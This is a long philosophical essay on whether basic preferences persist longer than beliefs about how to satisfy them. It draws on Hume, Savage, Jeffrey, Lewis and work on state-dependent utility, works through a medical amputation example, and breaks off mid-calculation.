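# Are basic preferences more robust over time than beliefs about how to satisfy them?

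## What the claim says and the argument for it

People and animals want some things for their own sake, such as staying alive, avoiding injury and having company. They also have beliefs about how to get what they want, such as that a berry is safe to eat or that a path leads home. The robustness claim is that new information changes these beliefs and the choices based on them, but leaves the basic wants in place. The claim has no standard source. Philosophers of action, decision theorists and ethicists have supplied parts of it, mostly while arguing about something else.

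For example, a woman is offered either of two lottery tickets and does not care which she gets. When she is told that the left-hand ticket has the winning number, she comes to prefer it, but her desire to win is no stronger or weaker than before. If her informant then admits to misreading the number, she will stop preferring that ticket but still want to win.

### Preferences, beliefs and means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as an agent's comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". A preference for survival is, strictly, a preference for being alive over being dead when nothing else differs. A man who would die to save his daughter can still have that preference, because the outcomes he is comparing also differ in whether she lives.

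To believe something is to take it to be true. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) retells the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's illustration of how beliefs differ from preferences. A man goes shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. A preference is like the shopping list, because if the purchases don't match it, the shopper has bought the wrong thing. A belief is like the detective's record, which is wrong and should be corrected if it doesn't match the purchases.

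Many preferences depend on others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Her preference for the wood is derived, meaning that she has it because of a more basic preference together with a belief. A fundamental preference, which many authors call intrinsic, is not derived from any other preference in this way. A person can want the same thing for both kinds of reason. Someone may like company for its own sake and also think that a group is safer than a lone traveller, and she will still like company if she stops believing it is safer. People also differ in which preferences they derive from which, since some want money because they think it will bring them respect, and others the reverse.

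An instrumental belief is a belief about which action or means will bring about something a person wants. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) explains an action by an intrinsic desire together with an instrumental belief. For example, a person wants to help those in need and believes that a certain stranger is in need and that some action would help him, so she takes that action. On Smith's account, a rational agent's desire for a means is proportional in strength both to her desire for the end and to her confidence that the means will work. Decision theory makes this idea exact as expected utility. In the simplest case, with one end and one means, halving the confidence halves the desire for the means but leaves the desire for the end unchanged.

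Some beliefs behind derived preferences are not about means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two cases. Someone prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, and she may drop the preference if she stops believing it. Her belief is about what the toothpaste will do. Someone else hopes to win a trip to Florida, and how much he wants it depends on the weather he expects there. Winning the trip would not change the weather, so his belief is not about what winning would bring about.

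### Willing the means and wanting the end

The best-known early statement of the idea is in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume argues that when we expect pain or pleasure from an object, we feel averse to it or drawn towards it, and this feeling extends to whatever we think causes the object. We use reasoning to work out what causes what, so when our reasoning changes, our actions change with it. But the impulse to act does not come from reasoning, because if we cared about neither a cause nor its effect, learning that one produces the other would not move us at all.

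We will a means only because we want the end. Hume calls such willing "only secondary". He writes that once he discovers an action will not have the effect he wanted, it "must become indifferent to me". His desire for the effect does not depend on that discovery.

He also argues from what sort of thing a passion is. A belief represents the world and can therefore conflict with the facts. Anger and thirst represent nothing, in his view, so no truth can contradict them. He accepts that people call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief or leads them to choose a means that will not work, but in both cases he says the judgement is at fault. His example is a fruit that he desires because he thinks it tastes excellent. If someone convinces him that it does not, he stops wanting the fruit but still likes delicious things. This is closer to the Florida trip than to the toothpaste,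 because his mistake was about the fruit itself rather than what it would lead to.

Hume's claim is weaker than the robustness claim. If he is right, facts cannot refute a wish for an end, but it does not follow that the wish will last, and he does not say it will. He ends the section by observing that whether calm or violent passions win out depends on a person's general character "or present disposition", and dispositions vary.

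### The argument in five steps

The case for the robustness claim can now take a stricter form.

1. People and animals have some preferences that do not serve any other preference.
2. Information bears on what is true, including which means will secure which ends.
3. So information revises only derived preferences.
4. The preferences for survival, bodily integrity and social interaction are fundamental.
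5. So these preferences persist while beliefs about how to satisfy them change.

The usual argument for premise (1) is a regress. A woman wants a bus ticket to get to work, wants to get to work to earn a wage, and wants the wage to pay the rent. If every preference served another, this series would either go on forever or loop back to its start. A finite brain cannot store an endless series of preferences. A loop would fit in a brain but would justify nothing, since she would want the ticket for the sake of the rent and the rent for the sake of the ticket. Someone who thinks preferences can support one another in a web will not accept that loops justify nothing. If loops are ruled out, the series has to stop somewhere, but the argument does not show where, or whether it stops in the same place for different people.

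Premise (2) is hard to deny, and there is evidence that information revises preferences that rest on mistakes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems influence what their users want, reports earlier research by the same group on students choosing their education. Inaccurate folk theories had shaped the students' preferences, and correcting the theories changed those preferences. This is what we would expect of derived preferences if the argument is right, but it doesn't test the claim about fundamental ones, because nobody would expect a student's preference for one kind of education over another to be fundamental.

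The step from there to (3) relies on an assumption missing from the list, which is that information changes a preference only by removing a belief that supports it. A fundamental preference has no such supporting belief, so on this assumption information can't change it. The assumption is false if learning a fact can change a fundamental preference directly, as news of a death sometimes seems to do.

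Premise (4) differs in kind because reasoning about the nature of preference cannot settle it. It combines three claims, about survival, company and bodily integrity. Hume gives some support for the first, since he counts "the love of life" among the instincts "originally implanted in our natures". He also lists benevolence and kindness to children, but a hermit could have these concerns for the good of others without wanting company. He does not list bodily integrity.

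Hume's starting point suggests a rival account, in which every aversion comes from the prospect of pain. An animal would then avoid injury because injury hurts, and its preference for an unharmed body would be derived rather than basic. Hume did not think that all wants work this way. He describes resentment that makes a person desire an enemy's punishment "independent of all considerations of pleasure and advantage to myself". But the rival account has to be ruled out separately for each of the three preferences. If a monkey wants company only because it expects to be safer in a group, then enough experience of safe solitude should end the preference, and the argument gives no reason to expect the preference to last.

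### Three meanings of "robust"

A preference can be "robust" in three senses. It can persist, meaning that the holder still has it at a later time, whatever the cause. It can resist information, meaning that nothing the holder could learn would change it. It can also be shared by nearly all members of a kind. Writers easily shift from one sense to another because a strong wish to stay alive might well be robust in all three, though other preferences are robust in only one.

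A man treasures a violin for fifty years because he believes his grandmother played it. In fact his father bought it after her death, but nobody ever tells him. His preference for this violin over others persists, although learning the truth would have ended it and hardly anyone else shares it. A boy loves the smell of petrol. No fact about petrol would make it smell worse to him, but by twenty he no longer likes it, and most of his friends never did. Nearly every adult in a country would rather have its banknotes than blank paper of the same size. They prefer the notes because they believe shops accept them, and this preference disappears within days if the government cancels the notes.

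In step (5), the robustness claim is about persistence over time, while steps (1) to (3) are about resistance to information. Only premise (4) concerns whether people share preferences, and only if "survival is fundamental" means that it is fundamental for nearly everyone.

One could treat persistence as part of what a desire is. Smith's earlier book *The Moral Problem* (1994) comes close to this in a passage that Sobel and Copp quote. He proposed that a belief tends to disappear when its holder has a perception that contradicts it, whereas a desire "tends to endure" and disposes the person to change the facts. For example, a thirsty man who sees that his glass is empty stops believing that it is full but still wants it to be.

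If this were right, part of the robustness claim would be true by definition. Sobel and Copp answer with examples of persistent beliefs and a fragile desire. Fred is sure that it will not rain, and he remains sure even after he sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain. Jim will not let any appearance shake his belief that 2 + 2 = 4. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but stops wanting them to win once they start losing. One might object that Sue really wants to support whichever team wins. Sobel and Copp reply that she can satisfy that wish only by forming a real desire that a particular team win, and the losses destroy that desire.

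The examples count against the definition but do less damage to the robustness claim, which compares fundamental preferences with beliefs about how to satisfy them. Jim's arithmetic is not a belief about means, and Sue's attachment to the 49ers may not be fundamental. Still, people can be as stubborn about means as Fred is about the weather, and go on trusting a remedy that has failed them for years. The claim is therefore plausible only as a statement about what usually happens. Even the 1994 definition would not have been enough to establish it, since it covers only how a desire responds to learning that what is wanted is not the case. A desire could survive that news but give way to other information.

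*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), which deals with learning people's moral preferences from their choices, cites earlier work making a related claim, that values are generally stable but people apply them inconsistently over time. For example, someone may put equality before efficiency all year and still judge the same case differently on Monday and on Thursday. This supports the idea that values persist. But the robustness claim is about choices that change because beliefs about means have changed, and the person in this example learned nothing between Monday and Thursday.

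### The premise that is missing

Even if (3) and (4) are both true, so that no information could remove a person's wish for company, she might lose it in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists physical changes that accompany changes in what people and animals seek. Feeding varies with blood sugar, sexual behaviour with hormones, and much else with age. The correlations are loose, and people can often resist these influences, but the entry treats the correlations as evidence that preferences do change. It also describes someone who, without discovering anything new, grows tired of her usual mustard and starts to prefer another brand.

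So to reach (5), the argument also needs the premise that causes other than information seldom remove the preferences for survival, bodily integrity and social interaction. Let *r* be the chance that a person loses one of these preferences over ten years, and *s* the chance that she revises a given belief about how to satisfy it over the same period. "More robust over time" means that *r* is smaller than *s*, so these other causes must remove the preference rarely enough to keep *r* below *s*. If (3) is true, information contributes nothing to *r*, but steps (1) to (4) don't limit how much illness, ageing, habit and boredom contribute.

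Beliefs about how to satisfy a basic preference can even outlast the preference. A lighthouse keeper who hears no news for thirty years may lose his wish for friends, though he has had no occasion to revise his beliefs about how to make them. Whether such cases are rare has to be settled by observation rather than by reasoning about ends and means.

### What it would mean for moral status

The claim matters for moral status, which a being has if its interests count morally for its own sake, because it would let us know what matters to a being without knowing its beliefs. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, imagines a mouse in pain that never thinks "I wish this pain would stop", and still counts its wish for the pain to stop. To find out what an unfamiliar organism wants, Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, suggests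 putting it in different environments and seeing what it brings about, while giving less weight to results that are common whether or not it is there. Beliefs are harder to infer from the outside. In a 2018 follow-up, *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, Oesterheld finds that assuming a being is rational works tolerably well for inferring its preferences but seems to fail for its beliefs. For example, a driver's information may imply a 0.01% chance of dying in a crash within the year, while the driver believes the chance is 0.0001%. Neither writer appeals to the robustness claim, and a method for inferring what a being wants now does not show that those wants will last. Persistence may matter less than the other two properties for knowing what matters to a being. If nearly all octopuses prefer an unharmed body, and nothing an octopus could learn would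 change that, its keeper can conclude that injury matters to it without first finding out what it believes about its tank.

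## How decision theory separates wanting from believing

Standard decision theory describes an agent with two sets of numbers. Probabilities measure how strongly she believes things, and utilities measure how much she wants them. When she learns something, her probabilities change, but in the standard treatment her utilities do not. An agent like this fits the claim that basic preferences are more robust than beliefs about how to satisfy them. Whether the theory supports that claim depends on whether it gives any reason for utilities to stay the same or theorists simply assume that they do.

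### Acts, states and consequences

The best-known version of the theory comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose book *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) describes every decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act attaches one consequence to each state. Savage's example is a man making an omelet who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. If he breaks the sixth egg into the bowl, he gets a six-egg omelet in the state where it is good and no omelet in the state where it is rotten. If he breaks it into a saucer first, he gets an omelet in both states but has to wash the saucer.

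A medical decision has the same structure. A woman has an infected limb and can have it amputated now or wait. If she waits, the infection will either spread and kill her or clear up and leave her intact. If she has the operation, she has a 95% chance of surviving it, whatever the infection would have done. Her utility is 100 for living with the limb, 70 for living without it, and 0 for dying. She doesn't know whether the infection would spread or whether she would survive the operation, so there are four states.

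| Act | Would spread; she would survive surgery | Would spread; she would die in surgery | Would not spread; she would survive surgery | Would not spread; she would die in surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | dead (0) | dead (0) | intact (100) | intact (100) |
| Amputate | without limb (70) | dead (0) | without limb (70) | dead (0) |

In Savage's framework only consequences have utilities of their own. Being dead scores 0 whether the infection or the operation killed her. The score of an act is its expected utility, which is the utility of its consequence in each state, multiplied by the probability of that state and added up:

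EU(act) = Σ P(state) × U(consequence of the act in that state)

Amputation scores 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 0 = 66.5. Suppose she thinks the infection has a 0.2 probability of spreading. Waiting then scores 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 100 = 80, so she waits.

The probability of 0.2 is her own estimate, and another sensible patient might have a different one. Savage did not believe that reasonable people with the same tastes and information would always act alike. A patient with the same utilities who put the probability at 0.4 would give waiting a score of 60 and choose the operation. An observer who saw only the two choices might wrongly conclude that the second patient cared less about her body.

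### What the utilities measure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how theorists derive a utility such as 70 from a person's preferences between gambles. They give the best outcome 100 and the worst 0, then look for the gamble between those two that the person finds exactly as good as the middle outcome. This patient would be indifferent between living without the limb for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of being alive and intact and a 30% chance of death. The 70 is not an amount of pleasure or of anything else a doctor could measure in the patient.

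The values 0 and 100 are arbitrary. If death scored 10, life without the limb 17 and life with it 20, amputation would score 16.65 and waiting would score 18 at a 0.2 probability of spread. She would make the same choices, because multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change her preferences.

For the same reason, utilities of this kind don't allow comparisons between people. Two patients may accept exactly the same gambles although one finds the loss of a limb catastrophic and the other cares little about any of the three outcomes. The same is true of one patient at two times. If depression halved the strength of everything she wanted, she would accept the same gambles as before, so her utilities would be the same. Constant utilities therefore show only that the relative strengths of her wants haven't changed. They can show whether she still prefers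 life to death, but not how strongly.

### How a test result changes the choice

Before deciding, the patient takes a test. It comes back positive in 90% of cases in which the infection would spread and in 15% of cases in which it would not. Her result is positive. Bayes' rule gives the probability she should now have:

P(spread | positive) = P(positive | spread) × P(spread) ÷ P(positive)

The top of the fraction is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The bottom also includes the false alarms, so it is 0.18 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.30. The answer is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6. In a thousand patients like her, 200 would have a spreading infection, and 180 of them would test positive. Of the other 800, 120 would also test positive, so 180 of the 300 patients with a positive result would have a spreading infection.

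Waiting now has an expected utility of 0.4 × 100 = 40, while amputation still has 66.5, so she chooses the operation. Her utilities for the three outcomes are still 100, 70 and 0.

She changes her mind when the probability of spread, *p*, passes the point at which the two acts score the same. Waiting scores 100 × (1 − *p*), which equals the operation's score of 66.5 when *p* is 0.335. She waits unless *p* is above that, and the positive test result raised it past that point. A negative result would have lowered *p* to about 0.03 and left her more confident in waiting.

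The patient still prefers an intact body when she chooses amputation, but the danger to her life outweighs that preference. If she placed no value on keeping the limb, life without it would score 100, amputation would score 95, and she would choose the operation as soon as the probability of spread passed 0.05. She would therefore have had it before the test. Her attachment to the limb raises the switching point from 0.05 to 0.335, both before and after the test. If a surgeon now offered her a drug that carried the same 5% risk of death but saved the limb, it would score 95 and she would take it over amputation.

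Suppose instead that the laboratory report is smudged, and she is only 80% sure that it reads "positive". She can then use a more general rule, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) sets out alongside the ordinary one. She works out what she would believe if the report were positive and what she would believe if it were negative, then averages the two, weighting each by her new confidence in that result. Her probability of spread becomes about 0.49 and waiting scores about 51, so she still has the operation.

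### Jeffrey's single measure

The example so far separates wanting from believing because it follows Savage's framework, which attaches utilities to consequences and probabilities to states. Jeffrey's own theory, published in 1965, does not make this division. Acts, states and consequences are all propositions, which can be true or false, and every proposition has both a probability and a desirability. "The infection will spread" has a desirability, and so does "I will wait".

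The desirability of a proposition is an average over the different ways in which it could be true. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, write the formula as follows, where *V* is desirability and the *S*s are possibilities of which exactly one is true:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × V(A and S)

Probabilities are part of the formula for desirability, so information changes how desirable things are. When the patient's test comes back positive, the desirability of "I will wait" falls from 80 to 40, as expected, since waiting was only a means. But the desirability of "I will be alive" can fall too. Before the test, the patient is almost certain that she will wait, so if she is alive next year, she will almost certainly have the limb. "I will be alive" therefore has a desirability of nearly 100. After the test, she is almost certain to have the operation, so if she is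 alive next year, she will almost certainly be without the limb, and the desirability of being alive drops to about 70.

The two figures for the desirability of survival are averages over different kinds of life, and the laboratory report changed the average. The robustness claim would therefore be false if it were about the desirability of survival in this sense. But the patient still ranks being alive and intact above being alive without the limb, and both above death. In Jeffrey's framework, the desirability of an outcome stays the same if the outcome is described so fully that nothing relevant to her remains open. Such an outcome can come about in only one way, so a change in her beliefs has no average to alter. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, note that on the standard picture desire for a fully specific proposition does not depend on belief.

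The zero point of Jeffrey's scale can move when the patient's beliefs change. He usually gave a desirability of zero to any proposition that is bound to be true, such as "either the infection will spread or it won't". On the usual interpretation, desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and a proposition that was bound to be true tells the patient nothing new. Zero therefore marks the value she already expects, which is 80 on the old scale when she plans to wait and 66.5 when the test has persuaded her to have the operation.

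| Outcome | Utility | As news before the test | As news after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive and intact | 100 | +20 | +33.5 |
| Alive without the limb | 70 | −10 | +3.5 |
| Dead | 0 | −80 | −66.5 |

Every figure in the news columns has changed, and life without the limb has gone from bad news to good. But the outcomes are still in the same order, with the same gaps of 30 and 70 between them. Someone who tracked only how the patient would react to news of each outcome would think her wants had changed a great deal.

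### Lewis's argument against matching desires to beliefs

Decision theory treats desires and beliefs as different attitudes that combine to produce a choice. Lewis (1996), in *Desire as Belief II*, agrees with Hume that they are different, and sums up the view by writing that our actions "serve our values according to our credences", where a credence is a degree of belief. He argues against the Desire-as-Belief thesis, according to which a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. On that thesis, if she is 90% sure that keeping her limb would be good, her desire to keep it is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

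If desires had to match beliefs about what is good, people would revise their desires in response to evidence about what is good, just as they revise beliefs about means in response to evidence about what works. A fundamental preference would then be as open to revision as a belief about how to satisfy it, such as an opinion about antibiotics.

Lewis's argument uses the condition that Bradley and Stefánsson call Invariance, which is that learning that something is true does not change how desirable it is. Let A be any proposition. If the thesis holds, the desirability of A equals the probability that A is good. It should also hold after the person learns A, so her new desirability for A equals the probability that A is good *given A*. By Invariance, the old and new desirabilities are the same. The two probabilities must then be the same as well:

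P(A is good | A) = P(A is good)

In other words, whether A is true can never be evidence about whether A is good. Ordinary learning breaks this rule. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the surgeons will amputate and a 0.5 probability that amputation would be good, and regards the two as independent, so that each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. A nurse she trusts tells her that at least one of the two propositions is true. This rules out the case where both are false and leaves the other three with a probability of one third each. The probability that amputation would be good rises to two thirds, but the probability that it would be good given that the surgeons will amputate is still one half.

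So she cannot at once match her desires to her beliefs about the good, obey Invariance, and learn from the nurse by Bayes' rule. Lewis kept Invariance and Bayes' rule and rejected the thesis that desires match beliefs about the good. According to Hájek and Pettit, versions of the thesis that require only a near match or a constant proportion also fail, because the two probabilities can differ widely.

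If Lewis is right that rational desires don't simply follow beliefs about what is good, decision theory gives limited support to the separation between wanting and believing that the robustness claim depends on. His conclusion rules out only one way in which information could control desires. A desire that doesn't match a belief may still change for some other reason, including something the person has learned.

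### The dispute over Invariance

Bradley and Stefánsson object that Invariance contradicts the theory Lewis was using, which was Jeffrey's. Take the proposition that a man will survive the year. Either he will or he won't, and by Jeffrey's formula the desirability of that certainty is an average:

V(certainty) = V(survives) × P(survives) + V(dies) × P(dies)

As the man becomes surer that he will survive, the second term approaches zero, so the desirability of surviving approaches the desirability of the certainty, which Jeffrey took to be constant. Once he is sure of surviving, his survival is neither desirable nor undesirable. Unless he was neutral about it from the start, learning that he will survive has changed its desirability, so Invariance is false.

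Suppose survival is worth 100 and death 0, and he gives each a probability of one half. His expectation is 50, so news that he will survive is worth +50 and news that he will die is worth −50. If the probability of survival rises to 0.99, the same news is worth +1 and −99 respectively. Bradley and Stefánsson find this natural, since someone almost certain to live through the day is not excited to hear that he will, but would be devastated to hear that he won't. They also point out that people will pay to bring something about only if they think it isn't already true.

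Lewis argues for Invariance on the grounds that a fully specific possibility includes all the facts about what is good, so we needn't consult our own opinions to decide how good it is. If pain were the only good thing and we were all about to suffer it forever, he says, that would be good by the terms of the case, although he thinks the case has almost no chance of being true. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this argument works only if each fully specific possibility includes a verdict on its own goodness. Someone can accept that it would be good if it rained tomorrow without accepting that there is a further fact about whether it would be good for rain to be good.

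The objection to Lewis need not count against the robustness of basic preferences. Learning that he will survive seems to weaken a man's desire to survive, but the gap between survival and death is 100 in both cases. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that Invariance can fail without any change in how worlds rank from better to worse, because the change comes from how Jeffrey chose to number them.

Schwarz goes further in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, arguing that there is nothing to dispute because whether Invariance holds depends on the choice of scale. Invariance follows from Jeffrey's formula if the values of fully specific worlds stay constant when someone learns A, but it fails if the value of a certainty stays at zero. Schwarz compares this choice to the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Stefánsson (2014) had earlier attacked Invariance in *Desires, beliefs and conditional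 desirability*, while noting that Jeffrey himself accepted a thesis that implies it. Jeffrey's position is easier to understand if two scales were in use.

Schwarz seems to be right about this, and if so, the robustness claim should be about how someone ranks complete outcomes and how far apart she places them. That version of the claim does not depend on which scale a theorist prefers. But neither scale is evidence for it, because Schwarz derives Invariance by assuming that the values of worlds do not change, which is what a defender of the robustness claim has to show.

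### If desires do follow beliefs about what is good

Even if Lewis's argument fails, the Desire-as-Belief thesis could still be false. Bradley and Stefánsson reject its simple form because of a case in which two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. We are nearly certain that saving Ann would be good, and we find saving both about twice as desirable as saving only her. If desirability equals the probability that something is good, the probability that saving both would be good must be nearly 2, which is impossible.

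Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes instead that a rational person desires a thing to the degree that she expects good from it. This allows for degrees of goodness and has the same form as the calculation for the infected limb, with 100, 70 and 0 now standing for how good each outcome is. Broome thinks that followers of Hume and their opponents can both accept this proposal, though they will disagree about where the 70 comes from. Humeans think that how good an outcome is ultimately depends on what people desire. Their opponents deny this and treat the patient's 70 as her estimate of something she could be wrong about.

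On the anti-Humean reading, information can change a utility. Suppose the patient meets several people who have lost a limb and decides that life without one is better than she had thought. The utility she assigns to it rises from 70 to 85. Amputation now scores 80.75, just above the 80 for waiting, so she chooses the operation even though she still puts the chance of spread at 0.2. She still prefers an intact body, but by 15 points instead of 30. What she learned has halved the strength of that preference relative to her preference for being alive and intact over being dead.

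A defender of fixed utilities can reply that "alive without the limb" was never a complete description of an outcome, because it covers both lives that go well and lives that go badly. Suppose such a life scores 90 if it goes well and 50 if it goes badly. Before the conversations, she thought the two equally likely, which gives 70. Afterwards, she thinks the chance of it going well is seven in eight, which gives 85. On this description, only a probability has changed. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker used redescriptions like this to argue that people's basic tastes never change. Both descriptions fit her choice between waiting and the operation equally well, and the expected utility formula gives no reason to prefer either.

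Bradley and List take a different approach. They divide each possible world into plain facts, such as whether an infection spreads, and evaluative facts about what is good. If a person treats the two as statistically independent, learning plain facts never changes her beliefs about what is good. Her desires for outcomes described completely in factual terms can then match her beliefs about how good those outcomes are, without changing whenever she gets a test result. Only evaluative information, such as a convincing moral argument, could change them. This would preserve a narrower claim, that basic preferences are robust to factual information.

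But Bradley and List don't suggest that people can always separate wanting from believing. The patient who learned from other amputees didn't, since she took facts about their lives as evidence of how good such a life is. Bradley and List write that when there are connections like this, it is no surprise if learning that something is true changes how we value it.

Hájek and Pettit suggest that whether something is good may depend partly on the state of mind of the person judging. What "A is good" amounts to can then change with her beliefs, so Lewis's proof, which needs it to stay the same throughout, no longer applies. Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy a victory to be worth much. It also threatens the robustness claim much less. If "good" means something like "good by my own lights", her desires can match her beliefs about the good without being open to correction by facts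 independent of her. The larger threat comes from versions in which goodness does not depend on her attitudes and she can get evidence about it.

### Why the utilities stay the same

Savage treated a series of decisions as a single choice of plan, which shows where the assumption of constant utilities enters. Before the test, the patient can plan to have the operation if the result is positive and wait if it is negative. The probability of a positive result is 0.3, in which case the operation scores 66.5. The probability of a negative result is 0.7, in which case waiting scores about 97.1. The plan scores 87.95 overall, compared with 80 for waiting without a test, so the test is worth having.

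This calculation applies the utilities she has today to a choice she will make next week. Suppose a second patient begins with the same utilities and makes the same plan, but the positive result horrifies her, and her utility for living without the limb falls from 70 to 35. The operation now scores 33.25 and waiting scores 40, so she waits.

Her preferences were coherent before the test and are coherent after it, though someone might call her irrational because the test has done her no good. She was always going to wait after a negative result, and now she waits after a positive one too. By her original utilities, a patient who will behave this way can expect 80 instead of 87.95. That is a loss only by utilities she no longer has, and by her new ones, carrying out the plan would have been wrong.

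The theory permits either set, because its conditions concern how a person's preferences fit together. Transitivity, for example, requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes expected utility theory as part of a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside which desires are appropriate. Bayes' rule governs how a person should revise her beliefs over time, but the standard theory has no equivalent rule for how, or whether, she should revise what she wants for its own sake. Some theorists make constancy part of a definition. The economist Ken Binmore, for example, reserves the word "intrinsic" for preferences that nothing we learn could change, but a definition can't show that anyone has such preferences.

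Even an argument that rational agents must keep their utilities would not establish the robustness claim, which is about people and animals as they are. Savage thought that people could not plan even a picnic by strictly applying his principle. In the case of the infected limb, the patient's utilities stay at 100, 70 and 0 by stipulation, so the model illustrates how choices can change while ends stay the same, but it cannot prove that anyone's ends do.

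## How to tell a changed preference from a changed belief

In January, a football supporter values two vouchers equally. One gets her a bottle of champagne if her team wins the cup final in May, and the other gets her the same bottle if it loses. By April she values the first voucher twice as much as the second. Perhaps she now thinks a win is twice as likely as a loss. Or perhaps she still thinks they are equally likely but has come to want champagne twice as much when there is something to celebrate. Her belief has changed in the first case and her preference in the second, but she would make the same trades in both.

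| What changed | Chance of a win | Worth of the bottle after a win | Worth of the bottle after a loss | Worth of first voucher | Worth of second voucher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her preference | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Her belief | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

If basic preferences are more robust than beliefs about how to satisfy them, they should change less often. Checking this requires a way to tell the two kinds of change apart.

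### Why choices may not be enough

Economists say that a person's utility is state-dependent if the same thing is worth more to her in one state of the world than in another. If we triple the probability of a state and divide the value of everything in it by three, the state contributes as much to expected utility as before. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas 2025) gives the general result that any set of probabilities will fit a person's choices, as long as it rules out no state she thinks possible and we adjust the utilities to match. So even a record of how the supporter would choose between every possible pair of vouchers could not show which row of the table was true of her.

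Tsakas illustrates the problem with the example of a woman whose husband is completely paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome and may recover within the year. For $10,000 she can buy a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she is indifferent to buying it. With the policy, she loses $10,000 if he recovers and gains $90,000 if he doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think recovery is nine times as likely as continued paralysis, which makes it 90% likely. But she may value money more if he is well enough to enjoy it with her. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to her then, the same indifference means that she thinks recovery is about 82% likely. If it would be worth nine times as much, she thinks recovery is 50% likely.

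These figures all give the same predictions about which policies she will buy, so an insurer can use any of them for that purpose. Predicting whether she will book a holiday for next summer requires the correct figure.

Savage's theory avoids the problem by assuming that a consequence has the same utility in every state. In a letter to the mathematician Robert Aumann, which Tsakas quotes, Savage admitted that the problem was serious and added that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

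Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that Savage's assumption may fail to separate a person's beliefs from her preferences even when it fits her choices perfectly. Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen in one state, 125 in a second and 150 in a third, and a woman is indifferent between getting a dollar in any one of them. If a dollar is worth the same to her in all three states, she thinks they are equally likely. But she must also be indifferent between 100 yen in the first state, 125 in the second and 150 in the third, since each sum is worth a dollar. If a yen is instead worth the same to her in all three, her probabilities are about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. Her choices fit both assumptions, so we can't tell from them which currency has the constant value.

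In other cases a person's choices do show that something is wrong with an observer's interpretation. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) describes a Mr Smith, whose wife is about to have an operation that is equally likely, he thinks, to cure her or kill her. If she dies, he will become more cautious about money, which Baccelli represents by valuing a prize at its square root instead of its full amount. Smith can bet on her death or on an event that has a 10% chance of happening and can happen only if she lives. For a prize of 100 he prefers to bet on the less likely event, because 0.1 × 100 is 10 and 0.5 × √100 is only 5. For a prize of 9 he prefers to bet on her death, because 0.1 × 9 is 0.9 and 0.5 × √9 is 1.5. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to Smith either way would have to conclude that he thinks her death both more likely and less likely than the other event.

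The football supporter's trades contain no such contradiction, because a win doubles the value of champagne to her however much is at stake. The bets of another of Baccelli's characters wouldn't contain one either. She is an expert who is sure a certain candidate will win an election, but she dreads the result so much that no payoff would matter to her if it happened. She therefore won't bet on him, and anyone who copied her bets would back the wrong candidate.

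### Evidence other than ordinary choices

One remedy is to ask people about choices they will never face. The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed also considering what a person would prefer if the questioner set the probabilities. An interviewer could ask the supporter to imagine that a coin toss will decide the final. If she would still value the first voucher twice as much, champagne is worth more to her after a win. If she would value the two equally, the difference came from her beliefs. Baccelli argues that every complete solution has to go beyond actual choices in some such way. However, her answer is only what she says about an imaginary final, and people can be wrong about what they would do.

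In 1961 Jacques Drèze suggested looking at what people do when they can influence events. Suppose the supporter can help the team win by giving up her weekends to work for it. If champagne is worth more to her after a win, she should work harder when she holds both vouchers than when she holds neither, because she will get a bottle either way and a win would make it worth more to her. If the bottle is worth the same to her after either result, the vouchers should make no difference to how hard she works.

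Baccelli's *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019) rejects the once-common view that the problem can be solved only when people have this kind of influence. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* shows that choices often determine both beliefs and utilities if people depart from expected utility in certain ways.

Tsakas's own solution uses real bets, but on a second question: whether the paralysed man got a drug or a placebo in a trial. His wife knows he had a 50% chance of each, but not which he got. She cares a great deal whether he recovers, but given either outcome, she doesn't care which he had. A dollar is therefore worth the same to her whichever he had, so her bets on that question reflect only what she believes.

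Suppose her bets show that she thinks it 80% likely that he had the drug if he recovers, and 40% likely if he doesn't. Let *r* be her probability that he recovers. The two figures have to average out at the known 50%:

0.8*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*) = 0.5

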